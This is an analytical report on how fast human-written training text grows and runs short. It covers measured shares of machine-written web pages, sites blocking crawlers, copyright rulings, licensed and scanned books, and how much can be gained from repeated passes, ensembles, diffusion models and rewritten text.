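Chatbots can't explain all of the decline in Stack Overflow questions. The yearly number of questions had already fallen by 28% in two years when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014, when monthly questions peaked. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* also finds a peak long before generative AI, using counts from the site's official API. PPC Land cites long-standing complaints that moderators were hostile to newcomers.

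*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) used a difference-in-differences design to separate ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow from the existing decline. It compared the change on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release with the change on similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less: Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. If all the sites would otherwise have followed similar trends, the extra decline on Stack Overflow is the effect of ChatGPT.

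The estimate was a 16% fall in weekly posts. It could be too low, since some people on the comparison sites may also have used ChatGPT. The study appeared in July 2023, so it covers only the first months after ChatGPT's release. It's good evidence that chatbots reduced public writing on the site, but it cannot show how much of the later collapse they caused.

*LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) used a simpler comparison and found that the number of questions with accepted answers fell by 26%, from 212,775 before ChatGPT to 157,187 after. The comparison has no control group, so the 26% includes any decline that would have happened without ChatGPT. Newer questions may also have had less time to get an accepted answer.

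The remaining questions may be more useful on average than earlier ones. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Sharma and Li of 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. They counted a question as novel if its topic labels had never appeared together before. Novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month, after ChatGPT's release. That increase can't have lasted, since the site received fewer than 1,672 questions in total in July 2026.

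The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026) on a study of 24,304 active contributors over 17 months. The most skilled and reputable users were more likely to leave, and the share of unanswered questions rose from 19.9% to 25.7%. The article doesn't name the study.

The loss is tiny when measured in tokens. Stack Overflow has about 24 million questions and 36 million answers. If each averages 250 tokens, the archive is about 15 billion tokens, and users added about 1.4 billion in 2016. Losing nearly all of that annual output would reduce the central estimate of new high-quality text by about 0.1%.

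The loss matters more for particular subjects than for the total. A model can learn about a new programming tool only if someone writes about it, and public discussions of problems with new tools are hard to replace. Programmers now ask chatbots many of the questions they used to post publicly. The company that runs the chatbot may be able to train on what its users write, but other developers can't collect it. If the same happened to forums, blogs and reference sites generally, public text could grow more slowly even if people wrote as much as before.

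### Could developers pay people to write?

A developer short of text could pay people to write more. Villalobos and colleagues consider 10 million paid writers producing 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. At 0.8 words per token, this would be nearly 90 trillion tokens, more than twice the size of the largest disclosed training set.

The number of words is far too optimistic, because it requires each writer to produce 7 million words a year, or more than 19,000 every day. Elsewhere, the paper suggests that a professional can write a 100,000-word book in six months. At that speed, 10 million writers would produce 2 trillion words, or 2.5 trillion tokens, a year. This would nearly triple the central estimate of new high-quality text, but the writers would still need 14 years to fill a training set as large as the largest disclosed one.

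The cost per word shows the same problem. If the writers cost $300 billion a year, 70 trillion words would cost less than half a cent each. At the more realistic speed, each word would cost 15 cents, which is believable for professional writing but far too expensive for trillions of tokens. Writing faster would lower the price, but probably also the quality, and many writers would be tempted to use a chatbot.

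Paying people to write makes much more sense in small amounts, such as the tens of millions of human-made tokens reported for DeepSeek's R1. Fifty million tokens is 40 million words, or a year's work for 200 writers at the slower speed of 200,000 words a year. Even at $100,000 per writer, that would cost only $20 million. Developers can afford to buy good examples for a particular skill, and the 2022 edition made a similar point about specialized subjects. Such purchases could improve models without noticeably changing g.

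### A range for the growth rate

No single measure justifies a precise value of g, but the evidence supports a central value of about 5%. The table shows what this and two more extreme values would mean for an indexed web of 510 trillion tokens.

| | g | Added in the first year (trillions of tokens) | Stock in 2030 relative to 2024 | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 5 | 1.06× | Deletions nearly cancel new pages, and longer pages add little useful text |
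| Central | 5% | 26 | 1.34× | Pages grow with internet users, by about 3%, and about half of the growth in page length is useful text |
| High | 10% | 51 | 1.77× | Developers keep archived copies of deleted pages, and the average user writes more each year |

The low value is close to the 1.3% that comes from measuring high-quality sources against the loosely filtered web. The high value requires both good archives and more writing per person, because growth in the user-based model otherwise falls below 10% even if nothing is deleted. A developer with strict filters could see faster growth in the text it values most, especially code, but would start with much less of it.

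All three values include machine-written text and pages that crawlers can't reach, so the human-written text available to developers may grow more slowly. The high value gives a stock in 2030 only 1.7 times as large as the low value does. At their historical rate, training sets grow by more than that factor in one year.

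## How much of the new text is written by people and open to crawlers?

The estimate that the stock of web text grows by about 5% a year includes pages that chatbots wrote and pages that AI developers can't collect. Without those pages, the stock of human-written text open to crawlers may hardly be growing, or may even be shrinking.

### Measured shares of machine-written text

Researchers run samples of web pages through detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of text written by language models. To count false alarms, they run the same detectors on pages from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, since people wrote nearly all of those.

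*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing company Graphite, ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 dated English articles from Common Crawl and averaged their results. Articles written mainly by machines made up 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release, and the share has stayed near half since early 2025. The company's first study used a single detector and found that machine-written articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Axios also cites a much higher 2022 estimate from Europol, that machines would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

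Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, 2026) sampled English pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, and ran a detector on the longest paragraph of each. By the end of that period, about 35% of new websites were machine-written or machine-assisted. The detector made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words, but they tested it on only 20 machine-written and 20 human texts at each length, too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent.

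*74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (Law, 2025) reports a study by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools. The company's detector found some machine-written text on 74% of new pages but classified only 2.5% as entirely machine-written.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) judged whole websites by 15 pages from each. This reduces errors, because a detector that misjudges one page is unlikely to misjudge most of the 15.

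Other studies measured the whole web, including old pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl releases for the Pew Research Center. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages in all languages and corrected the results for detector errors.

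| Study | Sample | Detector errors | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles | 1.4–1.8% false alarms, 0.1–2.0% missed | 50% of new articles, early 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages in 33 monthly samples | None on longer texts, in small tests | 35% of new sites, mid-2025 |
| Law | 900,000 new English pages, one per domain | Not published | 74% of pages contain some, April 2025 |
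| He and Govindan | 117,069 English sites | 0.12% false alarms, about 2% missed, many more with the newest models | 21% of new sites, early 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages | About 1% false alarms | 10% of all pages, July 2026 |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages | 4.5% false alarms and about 28% missed in English, before correction | 24% of all pages, August 2026 |

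### Why the estimates differ

Much of the variation in estimates of machine-written text comes from whether a study counts new pages or all pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of machine writing on 10% of all English pages but on 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. The second figure is less certain because only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date, according to Pew Research Center.

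The definition of a machine-written page matters as much. Ahrefs counted a page if even a small part of it seemed machine-written, while Graphite required more than half. If the Ahrefs pages were of similar length, Law's breakdown suggests that between a quarter and a third of their text was machine-written, which is close to what Dolezal and colleagues found.

The hardest difference to explain is between the Pew figure of 10% and the estimate by Visokay and colleagues that 33% of English-only pages contain machine-written text. Both used the same open detector on the same archive within about a month. If p is the true share of machine-written pages, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f its rate of false alarms, then

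flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

With f at 1% and s at 72%, Pew's 10% becomes a true share of about 13%, so correcting for errors explains little of the gap. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of the captures. If none of those pages contained machine-written text, 33% of the remaining pages would be about 19% of all pages. The rest of the gap probably comes from the detector's cutoff and how each team extracted the text. The detector flagged about 1% of old pages in the Pew study but 4.5% of old English-only pages in Visokay and colleagues' study, so the latter probably used a looser cutoff.

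The studies also disagree about the trend. Graphite finds that the machine-written share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues find that the share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year until then and by 8.1 since. Both results can be right if new pages keep replacing old ones, or if machine writing is now spreading mainly through pages that aren't articles. About four-fifths of the increase across all pages came from the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of small businesses and local organizations.

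In He and Govindan's sample, the share of new sites detected as AI-generated fell from 25% in the first half of 2025 to 21% in early 2026. The fall is probably a detection error, because their detector missed every test site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, so they treat their shares as lower bounds. A commercial detector caught all the newly built sites they tried it on, but would have cost over 300 times as much to run on the full sample.

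### Pages are not the same as useful text

A category's share of pages can be higher or lower than its share of useful text. In one group of sites that He and Govindan found, 18 sites with the same advertising account had published more than 290,000 posts, which added many pages but relatively little information. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs.

Ordinary quality filters may not remove machine-written text, which is usually fluent and long enough to pass. He and Govindan kept only 20.7% of the pages in their main sample after checks for language, length, quality and duplication, similar to those developers apply to training data. The machine-written share could therefore be higher among pages that pass such filters than on the web as a whole.

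Search engines don't reliably exclude machine-written text. In Bing's results for how-to questions, the median rank of mostly machine-written sites was 12, compared with 11 for other sites. Graphite says machine-written articles largely don't appear in Google, but the title of Ahrefs' *Google Doesn't Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content* (2026) suggests that quality matters more than authorship. Estimates of the stock of text that start from a search index will therefore include some machine-written text.

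Machine-written text seems to be less common in the sources that developers value most. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 6% of pages on .edu and .gov addresses contain it, compared with 30% on .com addresses. They also cite an audit that found it in about 9% of articles from 1,500 American newspapers. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites earlier estimates of just over 5% for new English Wikipedia articles and about 40% for contributions on Medium and Quora.

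These shares give a rough correction to the central estimate of 1.3 trillion tokens of new high-quality text a year. Removing half of the blog posts, 9% of the news and 6% of the government documents lowers the estimate by about 0.13 trillion tokens. Code is a larger uncertainty because programmers use models heavily. If models wrote half of the new public code, the total would fall by another 0.2 trillion, to about 1 trillion tokens.

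Language models could easily write far more than the year's new high-quality text. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company generated about 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, which is more than the largest disclosed training set. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, though such counts include the text that models read. Most model output stays in private conversations and software, but if people had published 1% of what OpenAI's models wrote at the 2024 rate, it would have equaled more than a third of the year's new high-quality text.

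### Sites that turn crawlers away

Website owners can list the crawlers they don't want in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, though many owners also forbid AI training in their terms of service or block crawlers outright.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined these restrictions on 14,000 domains that supply common training sets. In the year from 2023 to 2024, site owners used robots.txt to block crawlers from at least 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the share was at least 28%. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, but crawlers can't parse those as easily as robots.txt.

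*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to about 60% in May 2025. Only 9% of misinformation sites did so. A developer that respects these blocks therefore loses more text from reputable sites than from misinformation sites. Sites that block Common Crawl's crawler also drop out of its data, which probably makes the web look more machine-written than it is.

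Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. It also started testing a system that lets site owners charge crawlers for each page. Owners have a reason to block or charge crawlers, because bots use their servers without bringing in advertising revenue. Automated programs accounted for 57% of requests to the sites Cloudflare hosts, according to Cloudflare data reported by AGI-Signal (2026) in *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost.

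So far, these closures seem to have had little effect on models' general ability. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models with 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without pages whose owners had opted out by January 2025. General knowledge hardly changed, but results in specialized fields such as medicine got worse when the researchers also removed major publishers. The models were small and trained on a small part of the web, so these results are weak evidence about how closures affect a developer trying to use nearly all of it.

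### How the open stock can shrink

Machine writing and closures have a larger combined effect than the separate percentages suggest. Let n be the new text in a year and d the deleted text, both as shares of the stock. If m is the machine-written share of new text and x is the share of the stock that closes to crawlers, the stock of open human-written text multiplies each year by

(1 + n × (1 − m) − d) × (1 − x)

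In the earlier example, a stock of 100 units gains 12 in a year and loses 7. If machines write a third of the new text, people write only 8 units. If all the deleted text was human-written, the human stock then grows by 1 unit instead of 5. If sites holding 5% of that stock then block crawlers, about 96 units remain open. A developer starting today would therefore find less human-written text than a year ago, even though people wrote more than was deleted.

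| Machine-written share of new text | Share of stock closing each year | Open human stock after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 105 | 128 |
| One-third | None | 101 | 105 |
| One-third | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| One-third | 5% | 96 | 81 |
| One-half | 5% | 94 | 74 |

The rows with 5% closures are probably too pessimistic over five years. The closures of 2023 and 2024 followed the arrival of crawlers made for AI training, and the site owners most opposed to those crawlers probably acted first. Sites that have already closed to crawlers also can't add to the closures in later years.

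A developer with a complete archive loses less than the table implies. In the same example, it would keep the 7 deleted units. Even if a quarter of the 8 new human-written units were on closed sites, its collection would still grow by 6 units. Closures therefore harm new developers and public archives the most.

### The shortage of Chinese text

Text in a single language can run short much sooner. Chinese accounts for 1.3% of web content and English for nearly half, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). Much of what people write in Chinese is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which don't share it with outside developers. Chinese publishers have also begun to forbid AI training.

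If Chinese made up 1.3% of the 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, there would be about 6.6 trillion Chinese tokens, of which 0.7 to 2.7 trillion would remain after normal quality filtering. This estimate is rough because the 1.3% is a share of websites, not text, but it is far below the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3.

Chinese companies have nevertheless built the largest disclosed training sets, including Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, so most of their text must be in other languages or have been written by models. The shortage limits what their models can learn about Chinese subjects and usage more than it limits the size of the training sets.

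In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, self-driving vehicles and robotics. This data could be valuable for specialized systems, but those fields are unlikely to supply trillions of tokens of general Chinese prose. Opening the large platforms to other developers would probably add more text, though much of it would be private messages and short posts.

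### What the courts allow

In the United States, the main rulings so far depend heavily on how a developer got the text. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's scanning of purchased books for training was fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. But he ruled that downloading about 7 million pirated copies infringed copyright. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, and the court gave final approval in July 2026.

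Other rulings leave more doubt. In the same month as Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence that the company had harmed the market for their books. He added that training on copyrighted work without permission would often be illegal. Earlier that year, another federal court rejected a fair-use defense from Ross Intelligence, which had copied legal summaries to build a competing research tool.

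None of these trial-court rulings settles the question for other cases. In July 2026, publishers including Hachette and Elsevier sued Google, claiming that it had trained Gemini on books they had supplied only for limited uses such as Google Books. European Union law gives copyright owners more control by letting them opt out of commercial text mining in a machine-readable form.

For now, American law seems to limit the use of pirated libraries more than the use of text on the open web. If higher courts required permission for all copyrighted text, most of the current stock of text would become harder to use, since people hold copyright in nearly everything they write.

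### Books, licenses and conversations

Scanned books add text that was never on the open web. According to AGI-Signal, Anthropic began a secret program called Project Panama in early 2024 and spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of printed books. Workers cut off the spines, scanned the pages and sent the paper for recycling. The company ISBNdb now arranges orders of 1,000 to 1 million books for AI developers, and advertises that books printed before 2022 contain no text from modern chatbots.

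A supplier's proposal for Project Panama covered 500,000 to 2 million books in about six months. At 140,000 tokens each, 2 million books contain 280 billion tokens, more than the central estimate for all new books in a year. Scanning all 111 million books listed in ISBNdb would yield about 16 trillion tokens, roughly the size of Llama 3's training set. The amount of distinct text would be smaller because many entries are editions of the same work.

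Books can be cheap by the standards of AI development. An executive at the publisher Packt said that developers offer only about $10 per book for a permanent license, a price he considered unattractive. One trillion tokens of books would cost about $70 million at that price, but over $20 billion at the roughly $3,000 per work that Anthropic paid in its settlement.

Licenses for other text often restore access to pages that crawlers used to copy for free. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to the site's roughly 590 billion tokens of posts and comments. Agreements with newspapers can add paywalled archives, but news outlets worldwide publish only about 200 billion tokens a year by the central estimate.

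Conversations with chatbots could add much more. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) reported that users sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. If the average message has 50 tokens, users send about 47 trillion tokens a year, although much of that is repetitive, private or pasted from elsewhere. A developer that could use one message in 50 would gain nearly 1 trillion tokens a year. OpenAI can train on many of these conversations unless users opt out.

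## How far can existing text be stretched by repetition and rewriting?

Licensed archives, scanned books and chatbot conversations can add only modestly to the usable stock of text. Developers can also try to get more out of the text they already have by training on it repeatedly, changing the training method so that a model learns more from it, or having a model rewrite it. Villalobos and colleagues allow for at most a fivefold gain from repetition and none from the other methods in their estimate of the effective stock.

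### What a repeated pass is worth

Most estimates of the value of repetition go back to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on subsets of C4, a collection of web text. In some runs they fixed the amount of distinct text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied the model size and the number of passes. In others they fixed the compute and replaced more and more of the fresh text with repeats. They always repeated the whole training set, reshuffled it after each pass, and measured the loss on held-out text.

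Repeating training text a few times barely worsens a model's performance. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model after one pass over 178 billion tokens. Models about half that size showed no significant difference in their scores on 19 language tasks up to about four passes.

To turn these results into a formula, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each pass teaches the model a fixed fraction less than the pass before it. Adding up the passes gives, to a close approximation,

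D′ = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant R*, with a best-fit value of 15.4, sets how quickly repeats become less useful.

Four passes mean three repeats, so the exponential is e^(−3/15.4), or 0.823. D′ is then U × (1 + 15.4 × 0.177), or 3.7 times the distinct text. Sixteen passes give 10.6 times the distinct text. The fourth pass adds 85% as much as the same amount of fresh text would, but the sixteenth adds 39%. As the number of passes grows, the exponential falls toward zero and the total approaches 1 + R*, or 16.4, times the distinct text.

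This ceiling depends on a second discount in the fit. Muennighoff and colleagues also assumed that parameters lose value once a model exceeds the compute-optimal size for its distinct text, and they discounted the extra parameters with a similar formula, using a constant of 5.3. When they discounted only the repeated text, R* fell to 2.9 and the fit was only slightly worse, explaining 74% of the variation in loss instead of 78%.

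The table's third column shows how much fresh text a compute-optimal run would need to match the loss of the model trained on repeated text. It includes both discounts and assumes that the model grows in proportion to the number of passes, as the 20-to-1 rule requires. All values are multiples of the amount of distinct text.

| Passes | Effective text, R* = 15.4 | Gain if the model also grows | Effective text, R* = 2.9 |
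|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | 9.8 | 3.9 |

Villalobos and colleagues put the maximum gain at between 3-fold and 15-fold, probably based on the two fitted values of R*. They lower the top of the range to 5 because a 15-fold gain would require very inefficient training, and developers typically make one to four passes over their data. The formula supports this choice. A 15-fold gain takes about 38 passes, so it needs 2.5 times as much compute as training the same model on 15 times as much fresh text. A fivefold gain takes fewer than six passes and needs only about 13% more compute than training on five times as much fresh text.

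### When repetition makes a model worse

In the formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful. Real models overfit, memorizing their training text and getting worse at predicting text they haven't seen. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise in some of their runs, including models trained for 44 passes, but excluded such outliers from the fit because the formula couldn't represent them.

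The data behind R* are also more limited than the figure of 400 models might suggest. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) calls these runs the only public set that includes repeated text. It counts 232 combinations of model size, distinct text and tokens seen, of which 214 have a single run. In three of the 18 combinations with several runs, results differed between runs by as much as the typical error of the best formula the paper tested.

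Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, keep the original Chinchilla formula and add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is

P × R × N / U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant fitted to the results. Repeats still lower the loss through the usual term for the amount of text, but each one adds to the penalty. The penalty is larger for a big model with little distinct text, because such a model has more room to memorize.

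Lovelace and colleagues fitted their formulas to hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters and found that even this simple version beat the older formula, including on the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues. Lovelace and colleagues then used a more detailed version to choose a model size and number of passes for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The result was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, compared with 950 million parameters and seven passes under the older formula. They trained both models, and the larger one predicted new text better, with a perplexity of 17.7 compared with 19.3.

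*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* avoids relying on a fitted curve. For each run with repeats, it finds the amount of fresh text that gave a model of the same size the same loss. A second pass was worth between 87% and 102% of fresh text. The number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, was roughly

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where D/N is the number of tokens seen per parameter, including repeats. At 20 tokens per parameter this is 5.5 passes. The 4.5 repeats are then worth 2.25 fresh passes, which makes the whole run worth about 3.3 times the distinct text. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gives 4.9 for the same number of passes.

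Overtrained models tolerate more repetition. At 100 tokens per parameter, or fivefold overtraining, the half-value point is about eight passes and the gain is 4.6. For sparse models, the rule's result depends on whether all parameters are counted or only the active ones. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it gives 6 passes with all parameters and 13 with only the active ones. The experiments behind the rule used only dense models of at most 361 million parameters, so they don't show which count is right.

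If the amount of distinct text is fixed, larger models should repeat it fewer times. In separate runs on 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. With the best split of compute between model size and passes, the loss stopped improving at about the half-value point. Beyond that point, more compute made the model worse, at least with ordinary training settings.

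The arrangement of the repeats also matters. Repeating one part of the training set several times before moving to the next was much worse than spreading the repeats out. Concentrating the repeats on a few documents also raised the loss. This agrees with an older study that Muennighoff and colleagues cite, in which repeating just 0.1% of the training text 100 times made models significantly worse. A developer therefore can't make up for a shortage of web text by repeating a small, excellent collection indefinitely.

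### Using more compute to learn more from the same text

Regularization methods, which make a model less likely to memorize its training text, can reduce overfitting. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Lovelace and colleagues found that making weight decay ten times as strong as usual lowered their overfitting penalty by about 70%. Under the simple form of the penalty, developers could then repeat text about three times as often with the same penalty.

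Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a model could do on a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text and compared each method with a standard one that already used the best number of passes and the best model size. They measured each method's gain by how much more non-repeated text the standard method would need to reach the same loss.

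With ordinary weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With weight decay about 30 times as strong, the loss kept falling as the models grew, and the largest did as well as a standard model trained on 2.1 times as much text. Kim and colleagues estimate that an infinitely large model would match a standard model trained on 2.3 times as much.

Kim and colleagues got a bigger gain from an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Each model starts from different random parameters and sees the text in a different order, so it learns somewhat different things. Five 1.4-billion-parameter models gave a gain of 3.75. Their main result, a gain of 5.17, is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. They estimated similar gains for larger amounts of text, up to 1.6 billion tokens, but the usable web is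 about 60,000 times larger.

An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run, because every model in it has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this computation by distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of older ones. They generated text with an ensemble of eight models and trained one new model on a mixture of that text and the original text. The new model was an eighth of the ensemble's total size and kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over a single model.

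Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, found a more efficient way to build such a group. They trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens and saved a copy after every two passes. After a warm-up, each copy learned partly from the text and partly from the previous copy's probabilities. They ran two such series, totalling 256 passes, which gave them 128 copies to combine.

The new method's reported gain in data efficiency is 12-fold, or 12.9-fold with 960 passes, compared with an ordinary training recipe called nanochat. A conventional ensemble of eight models reached about 10-fold on the same scale, so the new method is only 20 to 30% more data-efficient than a strong ensemble.

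All of these gains take far more compute than one compute-optimal pass over the same text. For 200 million tokens, such a pass uses a model with 10 million parameters and takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Kim and colleagues trained their single large model, which had 140 times as many parameters, for eight passes, and this took more than 1,000 times as much compute. Mandal and colleagues' 256 passes took about 90,000 times as much compute as one compute-optimal pass over their text.

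Stretching 100 trillion usable tokens by a factor of 1,000 would take about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 30 times as much as the largest run Epoch AI projects for 2030. These methods will therefore be realistic much sooner for scarce specialized text than for the whole web.

Kim and colleagues tested such a case by continuing to train Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text. Eight models that repeated 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three sets of mathematics questions. A comparison model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with an earlier study's settings scored 39.2%. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold gain. Some of the gain came from better settings, since a smaller batch size alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

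### Diffusion language models

Another possibility is to change what the model learns to predict. An ordinary language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, while a diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Because the hidden tokens change every time, each pass over the same page gives the model a slightly different task.

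In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary autoregressive models, with up to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25 to 100 million tokens. They estimated an R* of about 500 for diffusion models. At that value, 100 passes over a dataset would be worth about as much as one pass over 91 times as much distinct text. With 100 million tokens, the best diffusion model was trained for 500 passes and the best ordinary model for 50. Earlier studies had found that diffusion models need up to 16 times as much compute as ordinary models when trained on each text only once, so the method makes sense only when text is much scarcer than compute.

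Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, tried this at a larger scale. They trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code. It overtook an ordinary model trained with matching settings.

Matching settings may not be a fair test, because ordinary models need much stronger regularization when data is repeated so many times. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. Stronger weight decay lowered the losses to 3.48 and 3.42, respectively. This removed most of the diffusion model's reported advantage, but it doesn't show that ordinary models are better, because the diffusion figures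 are upper bounds on the true loss.

*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It attributes most of the benefit to randomly hiding tokens, and finds that ordinary models with suitable regularization can do as well or better. Ni and colleagues disagree because adding noise to their ordinary models helped but did not close the gap with diffusion models. Xu and colleagues used a hundredth as much text as Ni and colleagues, so diffusion models could still have an advantage at the larger scale.

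Xu and colleagues also applied the useful part of diffusion to ordinary models, training each one on both the normal text and a copy with some tokens hidden. On top of strong weight decay, this gave a modest gain, equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. The finished model takes no more compute to run.

The table compares the main tests. The gains have different baselines, so they can't simply be multiplied together.

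| Method | Largest model tested (parameters) | Distinct tokens | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes | 8.7 billion | 44 billion | Loss within 0.5% of fresh text | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| Strong weight decay | 1.4 billion | 200 million | 2.1× over the best standard run | Kim and colleagues |
| Ensemble | Five of 1.4 billion | 200 million | 3.75× over the best standard run | Kim and colleagues |
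| Linked copies of a model | 1.8 billion | 100 million | 1.2–1.3× over a strong ensemble | Mandal and colleagues |
| Hidden tokens in an ordinary model | 1.4 billion | 200–400 million | 1.3× over strong weight decay | Xu and colleagues |
| Diffusion | 1.7 billion | 10 billion | Overtook an ordinary model with matching settings | Ni and colleagues |

Developers with spare compute can also add a stage of training before the usual one. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) studies this extra stage and presents it as an alternative to regularization and ensembles when natural text has run out.

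### Rewriting and generating text

Rewriting a page, unlike repeating it, gives the model the same content in new words. Memorizing the original wording then helps less, so training pushes the model more toward learning the content. Rewriting can also turn a badly formatted page into clear prose, which might save some text that a filter would otherwise remove. However, the rewriting model may leave out details or introduce mistakes.

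*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) lists rephrased web text among the alternatives to repetition. It also cites evidence that good text in one language can partly make up for a shortage in another, which would help developers who need more Chinese text, for example.

Developers already use rewriting on a large scale. In Nemotron-CC, for example, rephrased web pages make up 30% of the tokens, though that share doesn't measure how much more a model learns from them. Developers can also have far more generated text than they want to use, as the developers of the Tamil model Agaram did with translations.

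The benefit of rewriting is hard to measure because the rewriting model has usually been trained on much more than the text it rewrites. If a strong model rewrites text for a weaker one, some of that extra knowledge can end up in the rewritten version. The developer of the strongest model has no better model to do the rewriting, so experiments with small models may overstate how much rewriting would help the largest training runs.

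One experiment by Kim and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens and had it generate text without a prompt. They then trained a second model of the same size from scratch on a mixture of the original and generated text. The second model reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained without generated text. They estimate that a single model trained without generated text would have to be infinitely large to reach 3.43.

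The generated text contained no facts that the first model hadn't learned from the original 200 million tokens. The gain must therefore have come from learning more from the same text, much as an ensemble does, which is how Kim and colleagues interpret it. A rewritten page similarly gives the model another chance to learn what the original contained. An estimate of the effective stock shouldn't multiply the full gain from repetition by a separate gain from rewriting, since both draw on the same limited information.

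### Model collapse

The main objection to generated text is that models trained on it may get worse with each generation, a problem researchers call model collapse. Villalobos and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues, who found that training each new model on the previous one's output makes the text increasingly uniform and unrealistic.

Models trained on text from other models can lose rare facts. Suppose that one document in 10,000 mentions a certain plant, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 10,000 documents to train the next model. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the plant. In that case, the next model never learns about it and can't mention it in the text it generates for the model after that. Rare facts disappear a few at a time in this way, while common ones survive.

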